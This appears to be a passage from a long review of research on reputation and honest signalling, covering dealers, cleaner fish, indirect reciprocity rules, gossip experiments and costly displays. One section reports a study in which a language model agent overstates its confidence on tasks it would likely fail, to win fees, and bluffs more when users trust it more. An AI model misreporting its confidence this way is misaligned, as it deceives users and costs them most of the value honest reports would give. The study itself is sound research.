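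Jain proves that quotas can keep messages informative even if the receiver never learns the facts and the sender never learns what the receiver did. Kuvalekar, Lipnowski and Ramos had concluded in 2022 that repetition without feedback does not help a sender who wants the same response whatever the facts. The results differ because the earlier analysis requires each side to respond optimally at every point, whereas Jain lets both pass up very small gains. Jain's result depends on an investor following the quota rule even though this sometimes means ignoring a recommendation that is probably sound.

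A quota also limits only how often a sender uses a message, not when. A broker who earns the most commission on the worst shares would use the whole quota of "buy" recommendations on those. *Marginal Reputation* (2024) gives a general condition under which reputation works when observers learn only how often a sender takes each action. The sender must prefer the policy it wants to be known for to any other policy with the same mix of actions.

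### Promises and stated intentions

Promises raise a further difficulty, because an honest sender may be unable to keep them. In *A reputation for honesty*, Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2022) mention the manufacturer Lincoln Electric, which promised to share its domestic profits with its workers in 1992. Losses in newly acquired foreign operations then wiped out the surplus, making it hard to pay high bonuses.

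In their main example, a firm's costs are low or high with equal probability, and only the firm knows which. When it supplies high quality to a trusting customer, the firm earns 1 if costs are low and loses 1 if they are high. A firm known for always supplying high quality therefore earns zero on average. A firm known for keeping its word can earn 0.5 on average, because it learns its costs before it speaks and can promise high quality only when they are low.

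However, the firm may never get the chance to earn this reputation. If customers suspect that only a dishonest firm would promise high quality, an honest firm does better to promise low quality and deliver it. Keeping that promise doesn't show that the firm is honest, so the suspicion persists. Restricting the firm's choices slightly solves this problem. If there is a small chance each round that the firm can supply only high quality, and a small chance that it can supply only low quality, even an honest firm has to promise high quality sometimes. Customers then no longer take such a promise as a sign of dishonesty, and the firm builds trust by keeping it. In an earlier working paper of the same name, Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2020) calculated the minimum a patient firm is then sure to earn. If each restriction has a 1% chance, the firm earns at least 0.46 of the possible 0.5.

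The 2022 version also allows for firms that make a promise and only then discover they can't keep it. The result survives if firms usually know in advance what they can do and customers see little more than whether the firm kept its word. Fudenberg and colleagues give an example in which customers see every past promise and action, and the firm can again end up with less than it should. As with Best and Quigley's reviews, a fuller record can make a reputation for honesty less useful.

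Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2016), in *Communicating Intentions in Noisy Repeated Games*, tested how honestly people state intentions that nobody can verify. They had 312 people in Nottingham play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs. In each round, a player could cooperate, by paying 2 points to give the other player 4 points (in the "high" treatment) or 3 (in the "low" one), or defect, by doing nothing. After each round, the game continued with probability 7/8. The computer reversed each choice with probability 1/8, and partners saw only the result. In half of the sessions, players had to send a message with each choice saying what they had chosen, but they were free to lie.

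A player who announced cooperation and then appeared to defect might have lied, or chance might have reversed their choice. Over eight rounds, the average length of a game, someone who always chose to cooperate had a 66% chance of appearing to defect at least once. The chance of two reversals in a row was only 1 in 64, so a partner could reasonably forgive one mismatch but not a string of them.

| Treatment | Cooperation in first round, without → with messages | Cooperation overall, without → with messages |
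|---|---|---|
| High (partner gets 4) | 47% → 60% | 33% → 44% |
| Low (partner gets 3) | 39% → 28% | 25% → 21% |

Most participants were honest about their intentions, but they lied more in the low treatment. As a game went on, they deceived their partners less and, in particular, became more willing to admit defecting. Messages helped only in the high treatment, where players can sustain cooperation despite the noise if each stops cooperating after a defection. In the low treatment, the threat to stop cooperating works only if players can see each other's intentions, so a message announcing cooperation had little to back it up. Arechar and colleagues tentatively suggest that such messages may even have made players more suspicious.

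The experiment doesn't show how much of the honesty came from concern for reputation, because every treatment used repeated games and many people tell the truth even to someone they will never meet again. But a general dislike of lying wouldn't by itself explain why people lied more when cooperation paid less.

### Telling the truth until a lie is worth it

So far the receiver has known what the sender wants. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, considered a receiver who doesn't know whether the sender is a friend who shares the receiver's interests or an enemy. An enemy would claim to be a friend too, so the receiver learns nothing from the claim. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) proves a version of this for a single exchange of free messages. A sender therefore has to earn credibility by repeatedly supplying information that turns out to be accurate and useful.

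An enemy can tell the truth about small matters in order to be believed on a large one, like the dealer who is honest about every ordinary car but lies once a lie would bring in enough. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) write that in such relationships the sender typically builds trust, then exploits and destroys it. They found that a spy may similarly leave good intelligence unused for a while so that the target, thinking the spy knows nothing, acts more openly.

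A record of honesty on small matters may reveal little about the sender. If a receiver starts out 60% sure that the sender is a friend, and every enemy would tell the truth about small matters, a truthful record leaves the receiver 60% sure. If half of all enemies would have lied by now, the same record raises the figure to 75%. The record is informative only if some enemies lie about small matters, and they have the least reason to do so when a much larger prize is close. In the meantime, the receiver at least gets accurate information from both friends and enemies.

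The two sides may be able to choose how much is at stake in each round instead of waiting for a large matter to come up. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) studies this with the roles reversed, so that the sender's motives are known and the receiver may have a hidden bias. For example, an investor who takes advice from a financial adviser may secretly want to act differently from how the adviser would wish. The adviser stops giving useful information once the investor has acted on the bias.

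The right answer in each round is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and each side loses the square of the distance between the decision and its own ideal, multiplied by the stakes. A biased investor's ideal is the right answer plus b, so an investor who acts as if unbiased loses b² times the current stakes. Without the adviser's information, the investor would lose a quarter of the next round's stakes. The investor is therefore just willing to act as if unbiased when the stakes grow by a factor of 4b² each round. If b is 1, the stakes quadruple each round, and over five rounds the first has 0.3% of the total stakes and the last has 75%.

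Atakan and colleagues prove that if the investor's possible bias is large and the investor starts with a bad enough reputation, the best equilibrium for both sides always has rising stakes. The larger the bias, the smaller the stakes must start and the faster they must grow. A biased investor still acts on the bias in the last round, when most of the money is at stake. The adviser accepts this because even a biased investor does less harm with good information than without it. Someone listening to an enemy in Sobel's model gets no such benefit, and rising stakes give the enemy a reason to wait before lying.

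### The rewards of partial honesty

A sender can also lie some of the time, instead of being completely honest or committing one large betrayal. Suppose the car dealer could make a binding commitment to praise every good car and exactly half of the bad ones. Since one car in three is good, a praised car is then as likely to be good as bad, which is just enough for customers to buy. The dealer sells two cars in three instead of one in three, and customers gain nothing on average from listening. Economists call this Bayesian persuasion.

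Best and Quigley proved that a patient sender can earn as much from reputation as from a binding commitment only if receivers can check every claim perfectly and the sender's best policy under commitment is honest. "Honest" here means that each fact always leads to the same message, so a sender who never reveals anything also counts.

The dealer's best policy fails this test, because the dealer sometimes praises bad cars and sometimes doesn't. A dealer willing to do either must expect to earn the same from both, so each lie has to cost as much in later sales as it brings in now. A dealer who happened to tell the truth about every bad car would therefore earn just as much, which is only one sale in three. In an earlier version of the paper, Best and Quigley (2016) describe the result as cycles of trust, in which receivers catch a lie, ignore the sender for a time and then start listening again.

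If reviews are perfect, the dealer can solve the problem with a coin hidden under a cup. The dealer looks at the coin before describing the car, and praises a bad car only if the coin shows heads. After the sale, the customer lifts the cup. A lie told on heads was part of the policy, so customers don't punish it, and the dealer can sell two cars in three. If reviews are imperfect, the rating platform can bring the dealer arbitrarily close to the same result. Better checks on a sender can therefore enforce a profitable level of deception as easily as honesty.

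In *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty* (Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti, 2022), the sender gets almost the same payoff without a coin or a platform. Receivers think the sender might be a type that lies at a fixed rate, and an opportunistic sender can imitate that type. Suppose customers are 90% sure that a dealer is the type that praises 40% of bad cars. An opportunist could then praise every bad car and still be believed, because customers would expect praise for only 46% of bad cars (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1). If customers discovered a lie, their confidence that the dealer was the partly honest type would fall only from 90% to 78%, since that type might have told the lie too.

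Mathevet and colleagues found that a sender with a very high reputation lies at every opportunity, and receivers follow the advice anyway. A sender with a lower reputation sometimes tells the truth to build trust, but in their computations it almost always does so less often as its reputation improves. Imitating the most profitable kind of sender can backfire. If customers thought the dealer might be of a kind that praises 49% of bad cars, they would need to be 98% sure of this before an opportunist could lie freely.

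In *Repeated communication with private lying costs*, Pei (2023) replaced this fixed kind of sender with senders who all dislike lying, but to different degrees. If receivers know exactly how much a sender dislikes lying, and the dislike is too weak to prevent it, the sender can't earn more than an honest one, no matter how patient the sender is. If receivers are unsure, most senders can gain by imitating someone who dislikes lying more.

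### Why a better reputation can make lying more tempting

A trusted sender gains more from a lie because it changes people's beliefs more. Suppose customers think that the dealer either always tells the truth or praises every car. If they are 50% sure the dealer is honest, praise raises their estimate of the chance that the car is good from 33% to 50%. If they are 90% sure, praise raises it to 83%. If the price depends on this estimate, the more trusted dealer gains three times as much from a lie.

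In the basic condition for honesty, g therefore grows with reputation. But v grows too, since a trusted sender has more to lose, so a good reputation doesn't always lead to lying. The sender does better by lying when more trust would add little, or when one bad outcome would hardly reduce the trust the sender already has. Lying can also be the better choice when the sender can gain only at the truster's expense. Grant (2021), in *Trusting a Double Agent*, found that the more one intelligence organization trusts a double agent, the more inclined the agent is to work against it.

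*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) shows how trust can remove the penalty for lying. In its two-round model, an AI agent reports high or low confidence in a task and earns a fee whenever the user hands the task over, even if the agent then fails. If the user expects honest reports, they blame a failure after a confident report on bad luck, and the agent's reputation doesn't change. A fee-seeking agent would then claim high confidence every time, so completely honest reporting can't be an equilibrium.

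An agent whose reputation would survive a failure bluffs on every hard task. If one failure could end the user's trust, a patient agent bluffs only some of the time, though it bluffs more often when its reputation is better. Making this agent even more patient doesn't reduce its bluffing. Instead, in equilibrium, the user forgives failures more often.

Arghal and colleagues then put a language model in the agent's place and gave it its true chance of success on each task. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks that it would probably fail, and did so more often when the user's trust was higher. It bluffed 72% of the time where the theory predicts constant bluffing. One reason was that it estimated the chance of the user accepting a confident report at 68% on average, when the user always accepted. On real maths questions, the incentive to win tasks widened the gap between the model's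 stated confidence and its accuracy from 10 to 19 percentage points.

Researchers calculated that if the model bluffed at the measured rates, a user who took its reports at face value would lose 68% of what they could have gained from an honest agent. A user who knew exactly how often the model bluffed could recover only 29% of that loss. The rest is lost because confident reports no longer separate easy tasks from hard ones.

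## When bystanders watch

The taxi firm can punish the dealer because it buys a car every month. A private customer who buys one car every few years deters lying much less, and a dealer with many such customers could lie to each of them in turn. With indirect reputation, each lie does the dealer more harm, because bystanders stop believing the dealer too.

### What an audience adds

Suppose a sender meets one of 20 possible partners at random each round, and the chance δ that another round follows is 0.95. The sender can expect 19 more rounds in total, and 0.95 rounds with the partner it has just deceived. If that partner never believes the sender again but nobody else reacts, the sender loses 0.95v in expected future trust, where v is still the value of being believed for one round.

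Now let w be the chance that any other partner knows about the lie. With n partners, the expected loss becomes

[1 + w(n − 1)]/n × δv/(1 − δ).

If 30% of the other 19 partners saw the lie, the loss rises to about 6.4v. A sender that gains 3v by lying would lie if only the victim reacted, but would tell the truth once slightly more than 11% of the others knew.

| Number of partners | Only the victim reacts | 30% of the others also know | Everyone knows |
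|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.8v | 8.4v | 19v |
| 20 | 0.95v | 6.4v | 19v |
| 200 | 0.1v | 5.8v | 19v |

The more partners a sender has, the less it needs to fear any one victim. Bystanders still deter dishonesty in a large population if the share who find out about it is as high as in a small one. That is hard to achieve, since 30% of 200 partners, for example, is 60 people.

With 20 partners, if 30% of the others hear the dealer's claim about fuel consumption and half of those discover the true figure, w is 15% and the loss is 3.7v.

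In the formula, w is the same for every lie, but a sender that can see who is watching could choose to lie only when no bystanders are present.

### Cleaner fish and their clients

Cleaner wrasse are small reef fish that eat parasites off larger fish, called clients. A cleaner sometimes bites its client instead, and the client swims off while other clients may be watching.

Bshary and Grutter (2006), in *Image scoring and cooperation in a cleaner fish mutualism*, tested whether clients use what they see. According to Science News' *Fishy Reputations*, they put a bridled monocle bream in the middle of an aquarium with a cleaner at each end. One cleaner had a client smeared with prawn and worked hard to pick off the food. The other had a familiar client that was already clean, and largely ignored it. In 28 tests, the bream tended to stay nearer the harder-working cleaner. Because the researchers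 had arranged which cleaner would look helpful, the bream must have been responding to what it saw rather than to a lasting difference between the cleaners.

The cleaners in that test couldn't see the bream, but in 2011 Pinto and colleagues tested whether an audience changes how cleaners behave. According to Practical Fishkeeping's *Cleaners perform better in front of an audience*, they filmed cleaners at work for ten minutes, with another potential client in a nearby shelter in half of the trials. Clients jolted less often when the bystander was there, which the researchers took to mean that cleaners cheated less. The University of Queensland, where one of the researchers worked, reported that bystanders also avoided cleaners they had seen biting.

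The cleaners adjusted to the audience immediately, without training. But Scientific American's *Good cleaners* points out that the fish were caught in the wild and had probably learned to do this before the experiment.

The cleaners' case is easier than most cases of lying for two reasons. A bystander can see a client jolt when it is bitten, so it doesn't need to check a claim against facts that come out later. And a bystander that avoids a biter protects itself, so it needs no further reason to punish. Bshary and Grutter argue that indirect reputation has to begin with bystanders that benefit from the information in this way, and could only later support the more puzzling human habit of helping strangers who will never repay the favour.

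### Who deserves help?

Most theory about bystanders concerns that human habit. The standard model is the donation game, in which a donor can give up C to provide a recipient with a larger benefit, B. Partners keep changing, so the recipient probably can't return the favour. Observers then give the donor a good or bad reputation, and later donors help only people with a good one.

In *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025) calculated what a good reputation is worth when everyone knows everyone else's. If observers judge donors only by their latest act and by who the recipient was, a good reputation is worth exactly B. A player is equally likely to be donor or recipient in each round, so on average it will be a recipient once before it next acts as donor and gets a new reputation.

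If the next donor knows the player's reputation only with probability w, and otherwise helps, a good reputation is worth wB. Helping therefore pays when wB is more than C, or

w > C/B.

With B at 3 and C at 1, more than a third of future donors have to know. Mistakes also reduce the return from helping. If observers know about every act but misjudge 10% of them, helping raises the chance of a good reputation from 10% to 90%, so it brings in 0.8B instead of B.

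A single refusal does the refuser so little harm because the next act of help erases its effect on their reputation. Glynatsi and colleagues also analysed rules under which an old reputation influences the new one. If a bad reputation now made a good one after the next act 50 percentage points less likely, a good reputation would be worth 2B. The 20-partner example is more extreme because those who know about a lie never trust the sender again.

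An assessment rule turns an observed act into a good or bad reputation. Nowak and Sigmund proposed the simplest rule, image scoring, in 1998. It treats helping as good and refusing as bad, whoever the recipient is. People who refuse to help a known miser therefore get a bad reputation too. If a donor gains 3 from a good reputation and loses 1 by helping, the donor does better by helping the miser. Nobody then has a reason to punish misers, so people gain by being one.

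Observers can avoid this by taking the recipient's reputation into account. The table shows how four rules assess the donor.

| Assessment rule | Helps a good recipient | Refuses a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Simple standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| Stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |
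| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |

A donor can refuse to help a miser and keep a good reputation under simple standing or stern judging, but under shunning, anyone who meets a miser gets a bad reputation whether or not they help.

In the 2000s Ohtsuki and Iwasa searched through 4,096 possible rules, including some that also use the donor's own earlier reputation. They found eight that keep cooperation high and resist invasion by players who behave differently. These "leading eight" include simple standing and stern judging. Under all eight, good donors help good recipients and keep their reputation, and anyone who refuses a good recipient becomes bad. A good donor can refuse a bad recipient and stay good, and a bad donor can recover by helping a good recipient. The eight differ in how helping a bad recipient affects the donor's reputation, and in what they prescribe when two bad players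 meet.

In *Stern-Judging*, Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006) found that stern judging beat other rules in simulations across a wide range of benefits. They set up 64 tribes of 64 players, each tribe with its own rule, and let tribes with higher earnings impose their rules on others. They attribute stern judging's success to its lack of ambiguity, since every encounter offers one good move and one bad one, and a single good move restores a bad reputation. But they assumed that one observer's verdict reached the whole tribe without error, and that observers made only one mistake in a thousand.

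People don't seem to follow stern judging. *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity* (Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani, 2020) reports three experiments in Japan with 200 participants each. In one, a restaurant worker refuses to cover the night shift for a colleague who often skips work for selfish reasons. Participants rated the refusal as neither good nor bad. They rated helping such a colleague as good, although it would be bad under stern judging.

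A follow-up, *Gradual reputation dynamics evolve and sustain cooperation in indirect reciprocity* (Yamamoto, Okada and Suzuki, 2025), used 18 scenarios with good, neutral and bad characters. Helping raised a donor's reputation one level and refusing lowered it one level, except that refusing a bad recipient left it unchanged. In simulations with this rule, players who helped both good and neutral recipients eventually took over, and nearly everyone cooperated. People can therefore sustain cooperation without admiring a justified refusal, at least when everyone agrees on reputations.

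One act can also affect several people at once. In *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied groups of three who contribute to a common pool. They found 128 assessment rules that kept cooperation high even when contributing brought little benefit. Under all of them, players contribute when both others have good reputations, and a player with a good reputation refuses if exactly one of the others has a bad one. Twelve of the 128 can also leave a population stuck with almost everyone having a bad reputation, because players with bad reputations have too few chances to restore them.

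### From refusing help to telling lies

These rules don't carry over to honesty unchanged. Someone who refuses to help a miser does the same thing that gave the miser a bad reputation, so observers need to know who the recipient was. A customer can punish a lying dealer by no longer believing him, which isn't itself a lie, so observers can treat every lie as bad without harming the reputations of people who punish liars. The customer also has a selfish reason to ignore a known liar, whereas a donor under image scoring has no selfish reason to refuse a miser.

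The difficulty returns when agents both send and receive signals, because someone may lie to a known liar. Observers who adapted simple standing to signals would excuse that lie. Observers who adapted stern judging would excuse it too, but would condemn anyone who told the liar the truth, so a shopkeeper who gave a known liar correct directions would lose their own good reputation.

How observers should respond to a lie depends on what they want to predict. A shopkeeper who lies only to liars is still a reliable source for everyone else, so an honest observer could sensibly overlook those lies. But an observer with a bad reputation, even an undeserved one, should take them as a warning. Observers therefore have a reason to disagree about the same person.

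The models of assessment rules described here are about help, and they include observers who miss some acts, misread others or disagree about who is good. Nakamura and Masuda (2011), in *Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation*, also allowed for observers who have to judge an act without knowing the players' reputations. Best and Quigley studied honesty, modelling customers who read a public record of claims and unreliable reviews. None of these models has bystanders who hear a claim, learn the truth late or never, and have to decide whether a lie to a liar counts as bad. The 20-partner calculation doesn't cover this case either, because it takes w as given and assumes that everyone who knows about a lie treats it as bad.

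### When observers disagree

Ohtsuki and Iwasa assumed that everyone always agrees about everyone else's reputation. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* describes their framework as having a central authority that notes each act and assigns a reputation. Bystanders who judge for themselves may disagree because they see different acts or interpret the same act differently.

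Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, found that most of the leading eight strategies become unstable when observers sometimes misperceive what they see. Even when players adopt one of the eight, cooperation can fall considerably if errors are common.

Under stern judging, one mistake can spread through a group. If Ann wrongly believes that Bob refused to help a good person, she refuses to help him, and everyone who thinks well of Bob then thinks badly of her. When Carol helps Bob, Ann thinks badly of Carol for helping someone she considers bad. The group can end up split into camps that consider each other bad, even though everyone follows the same rule.

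*Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (Murase and Hilbe, 2024) traced the problem to how closely opinions match. They can range from fully shared, where everyone has the same opinion of each person, to independent, where knowing what Ann thinks of Bob reveals nothing about what Carol thinks of him. The table describes a population whose members help only people they consider good, and in which observers misjudge 2% of acts. Its values come from Murase and Hilbe's formula for independent opinions and Glynatsi and colleagues' formula for shared ones.

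| Assessment rule | Good reputations when opinions are shared | Good reputations when opinions are independent |
|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | 50% | 50% |
| Simple standing | 98% | 88% |
| Stern judging | 98% | 50% |
| Shunning | 50% | 2% |

Image scoring does badly even when opinions are shared, because one mistaken bad reputation leads the next donor to refuse, which gives that donor a bad reputation too. Stern judging loses all its value when observers form their opinions independently. Half of them think the recipient is bad and disapprove of helping, which cancels the approval from the rest. On average, helping then has no effect on a donor's reputation, so donors do better by refusing everyone.

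Simple standing holds up better, but it isn't stable either. A donor's reputation depends on the observer's opinion of the recipient, which the donor can't infer from its own. With the values in the table, helping raises the chance of a good reputation by 84 percentage points on average. If B is at least 1.2 times C, the donor does best by helping everyone, including people it considers bad, so punishment disappears. Murase and Hilbe proved that no assessment rule can make selective helping evolutionarily stable when opinions are independent.

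The obvious remedy is to bring opinions closer together, either by having more people watch the same events or by letting them compare notes through gossip. Murase and Hilbe found that cooperation is easier to establish when opinions match more closely. Agreement helps even if it is sometimes mistaken, because a donor can then predict how others will judge a refusal.

Observers can also use graded scores. Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, simulated players who add a point for each good act they see and subtract one for each bad act, within fixed limits. Anyone with a score of zero or more counts as good. With only two possible scores, one misread act can turn a good reputation bad, but someone with a score of 3 must lose a net four points to become bad. An observer who misreads 10% of acts has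 a 1 in 10,000 chance of misreading the next four.

With these scores, four of the leading eight kept cooperation well above 75% even when observers misread one act in ten. Groups also recovered from a single disagreement more reliably and in fewer steps. But this tolerance also means that, on a scale from −5 to 5, a player with a perfect score can refuse to help five good people in a row and still count as good, much as the dealer can hide a few false claims among honest mistakes.

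Simple records are a third option. Under standing and related rules, judging one refusal requires knowing the recipient's reputation, which depends on how the recipient treated others, and so on without end. This takes a lot of memory and allows disagreement. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019), in *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity*, instead counted how often each player had defected, for whatever reason. Two players who meet cooperate only if both have fewer than a set number of recorded defections.

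Their players face a prisoner's dilemma, in which both choose at once whether to cooperate. On a scale where mutual cooperation is worth 1 to each player and mutual defection 0, let x be the extra gain from defecting against a cooperator and y the loss from cooperating with a defector. These strategies can give players a strict incentive to cooperate only if

x < y/(1 + y).

If x is 0.5 and y is 2.5, up to 71% of players can be cooperators when lives are long and mistakes are rare. The condition ensures that a player one defection away from a bad record still prefers to defect against a bad partner. If cooperating with a bad partner were only slightly unpleasant, the player would do it to protect their record, and bad partners would go unpunished.

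The donation game never meets this condition, because helping lowers a player's payoff by C whatever the other player does, so x and y are equal. If agents punish liars by lying back, a simple count of lies might fail for the same reason. It would work only if telling the truth to a liar lowered an agent's payoff much more than telling it to an honest partner. The problem doesn't arise if agents punish liars by ignoring them, because ignoring a liar doesn't add to anyone's count of lies.

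### Own experience or other people's?

A receiver that has both dealt with a sender and watched it deal with others must decide how much weight to give each kind of evidence. *A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity* (Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2021) compares the two in a single model. Players meet in random pairs and play a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating costs C and gives the partner B. Some players judge a partner only by how it treated them. Others also count how it treated everyone else, but misread those interactions with probability ε.

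Own experience can sustain cooperation if the chance that the same two players meet again is at least C/B. For players who also watch others, the chance has to be at least

C/(B + (N − 2)[(1 − 2ε)B − C]),

where N is the size of the population. The next table uses a population of 21, as in the example of a sender with 20 partners, with B at 3 and C at 1.

| Share of bystanders' observations that are wrong (ε) | Lowest chance of meeting again, own experience only | Lowest chance of meeting again, counting everything |
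|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| 20% | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| 30% | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| 35% | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 40% | 0.33 | Impossible |

In the 20-partner example, the chance of meeting the same partner again is 0.49, so either direct experience or watching others would be enough to keep signals honest, unless bystanders were wrong more than a third of the time. With 40 partners, the chance would be 0.32, slightly too low for direct experience alone, so agents would also need to watch others.

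This comparison favours players' own experience in one respect, because they never misread what happens to them. When Schmid and colleagues made both kinds of observation equally unreliable, watching others could sustain cooperation wherever players' own experience could. They also proved that relying partly on each never makes cooperation possible where neither would work alone.

These results rely on generous scoring, a forgiving version of image scoring. A player cooperates with anyone who cooperated last time and forgives a defection with a fixed probability, set so that the gain from defecting equals the later loss. Players then can't do better by helping defectors to protect their own reputations, which solves image scoring's problem. But they also do no worse if they depart from the rule. Clark and colleagues consider such incentives too weak to explain cooperation, and Murase and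 Hilbe note that other strategies can drift into the population. Schmid and colleagues reply with simulations in which players learn similar strategies by imitation and trial and error.

Those simulations had 50 players, a benefit five times the cost and no misread observations. They show how much time populations spent near cooperative strategies.

| Chance of meeting again | Own experience only | Counting everything |
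|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15% | 64% |
| 1 (meetings never end) | 94% | 75% |

When players watch each other's interactions, a defector can gain less, because everyone learns of a defection at once. This advantage disappears when meetings never end, since each victim has time to respond. Players who judge others by everything they see also struggle when they are few in a population of defectors. They lose their own good reputation by refusing to help, and they earn high payoffs only once there are many of them. A high rate of random experimentation therefore harms this strategy more than one that relies on a player's own experience.

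*The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity* (Pal, Hilbe and Glynatsi, 2024) adds players who treat each new partner as their last partner treated them. A customer who distrusts all dealers after being cheated by one behaves like this. This rule can sustain cooperation in principle, but it leaves little room for forgiveness. In the 20-partner example, with B at 3, C at 1 and 10% of bystanders' observations wrong, players can forgive up to 32% of defections if they rely on their own experience, 57% if they count everything, and only 4% if they blame everyone for what their last partner did.

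Populations restricted to this blanket rule mostly ended up defecting, even when the same players met many times. When players could choose how to weigh the evidence and learned mainly by imitation, the rule often undermined cooperation that would otherwise have been possible. When players experimented more, stable cooperation emerged through their own experience. Blanket suspicion has the same drawback as the capuchins' distrust of every caller near contested food.

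### When a costly display misleads the audience

People can also seek a reputation by doing something difficult in public. At an annual festival in a village in South India, some Hindu residents walk across hot coals or pierce their bodies with up to 101 spears to fulfil vows to the village goddess. Others take these acts as evidence of devotion and character. Supporters walk with the performers, give them water and put garlands on them, so onlookers also see how well connected each performer is.

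Dumas, Barker and Power (2021), in *When does reputation lie?*, report that among villagers who performed the most demanding acts, those with more social support beforehand gained more reputation. To find out how this could happen, they built a model in which people are of high or low quality. A display costs low-quality people more (0.4 against 0.2), so it should be a signal that is hard to fake. High-quality performers also succeed 80% of the time, against 60% for low-quality performers.

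In one version, onlookers treat prominence as evidence of quality. Before seeing the outcome, they are 10% sure that the least prominent performer is of high quality and 90% sure that the most prominent one is. With these values, everyone of average or greater prominence performs regardless of quality, so onlookers can learn about them only from whether the performance succeeds. If someone of average prominence walks the coals without falling, onlookers' confidence rises from 50% to 57%. If the most prominent person falls, onlookers are still 82% sure that this person is of high quality.

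Dumas and colleagues call this protection a "reputational shield". In simulations with 300 people, low-quality people who started out prominent kept their standing for many rounds, until failed displays and private dealings gradually exposed them. When prominence did not influence how onlookers read a display, the display usually separated the two types quickly.

In a second version, prominence increases the benefit of a good reputation, for instance because more people hear about a successful display. For someone below about 0.32 on a prominence scale from 0 to 1, the burden of the display would then outweigh the benefit of even a perfect reputation. High-quality people who start out obscure therefore never perform. Others judge them accurately in private dealings, but they have too few such dealings to become well known. Dumas and colleagues call this a "reputational poverty trap" and suggest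 that it could reinforce inequalities of gender and caste, since women and Dalits in the village often start with less support or standing.

Better memory doesn't necessarily correct these errors. The shield lasted longer when people never forgot anything, because their mistaken first impressions kept counting as much as later evidence.

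## When reputation travels by report

In the 20-partner example, a sender who gained 3v from a lie would still tell the truth if slightly more than 11% of the uninvolved partners found out. Few of those partners will have heard the dealer's claim themselves. Most people learn about a dealer from someone else, through a neighbour's complaint or an online review. Reports can reach far more partners than direct observation can, so they are often the easiest way to raise w, the chance that an uninvolved partner knows about a lie.

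But a report is itself a signal, and a false one takes little effort to send, so if reports are to keep dealers honest, something has to keep reporters honest. If reporters stay honest to protect their own reputations, the same problem recurs, because people learn about those reputations from reports too. The regress stops only where people can check a report against their own experience, or where the reporter has no reason to lie.

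### What a rumour is worth

Suppose one dealer in five is a liar, and reporters are right 80% of the time about liars and honest dealers alike. Out of 100 dealers, a reporter would accuse 16 of the 20 liars and 16 of the 80 honest dealers. One accusation therefore raises the chance that a dealer is a liar from 20% to 50%. A second reporter who judged the 32 accused dealers independently would accuse about 13 of the liars and 3 of the honest ones, so two independent accusations raise the chance to 80%. If the second reporter only repeats the first, the chance stays at 50%.

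| What the listener hears | Chance that the dealer is a liar |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% |
| One accusation | 50% |
| Two independent accusations | 80% |
| Three independent accusations | 94% |
| One accusation and one independent defence | 20% |
| Five people repeating one accusation | 50% |
| The same five people, if the listener wrongly treats them as independent | 99.6% |

A listener who doesn't know where each report came from can become almost certain on the strength of a single reporter's word.

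Reporters' motives also affect how much a listener can learn from their reports. Suppose one reporter in four is a rival who accuses every dealer. An accusation from an unknown reporter then raises the chance of guilt only to 35%. A defence still lowers it to 6%, because rivals never defend anyone. A listener who could recognise the rivals would ignore them and learn as much from the other reporters as in the original example.

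A listener can also judge the reporter by the report. *A Reputation Game Simulation* (Enßlin, Kainz and Bœhm, 2022) models agents who talk only about how honest they and the others are. A listener decides whether to believe a statement based partly on the speaker's reputation and partly on how well the statement fits what the listener already thinks. Liars exploit this by repeating the listener's opinion with a slight change. The agents get little firm evidence, although most have a 10% chance of "blushing" when they lie. The simulated groups developed echo chambers, and their opinions sometimes froze. It is reasonable to doubt a report that contradicts everything else one has heard, but this doubt protects false beliefs as well as true ones.

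### Asking for a second opinion

Two independent reports are much stronger evidence than one, so listeners could check a rumour with others before believing it. *Evaluating mechanisms that could support credible reputations and cooperation* (Samu and Takács, 2021) tested this with 234 students in Budapest, who played prisoner's dilemmas with changing partners. From the sixth round on, they could also send each other happy, neutral or sad faces about other players, and they privately scored everyone's trustworthiness from 0 to 100.

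These students had a reason to lie. Each had five rivals and earned more or less depending on how their average score compared with their rivals' scores. Under high competition, each point of difference was worth 20 forints, so a 25-point lead earned 500 forints, as much as a player gained by defecting against a cooperator. Under low competition, each point was worth 2 forints.

In the control treatment, a player's second message of the round could be about someone new. In the cross-checking treatment, listeners could instead ask another player for a second message about the same person. A third treatment tested social bonds by letting the listener give the sender a message in return.

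| Treatment | Average cooperation | Average trust score |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 41.8% | 47.9 |
| Cross-checking | 30.9% | 37.5 |
| Social bonding | 40.3% | 41.8 |

Players sent more negative messages about rivals than about others. Cross-checking removed this bias when competition was low, but not when it was high, which was when players gained the most from lying.

Even where cross-checking made gossip more honest, it didn't make people cooperate more. Samu and Takács report that players often received conflicting messages about the same person and became more cautious. The treatment also reduced gossip, because players could send a second message only if someone asked for it. Players used 74% of their opportunities to gossip, compared with 95% in the control. Some of the difference in cooperation may therefore come from having fewer reports about fewer people.

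The bonding treatment was a weak test of social bonds, since exchanging smiley faces with a stranger is unlikely to create a friendship. It made listeners respond more strongly to positive messages but had little effect on cooperation.

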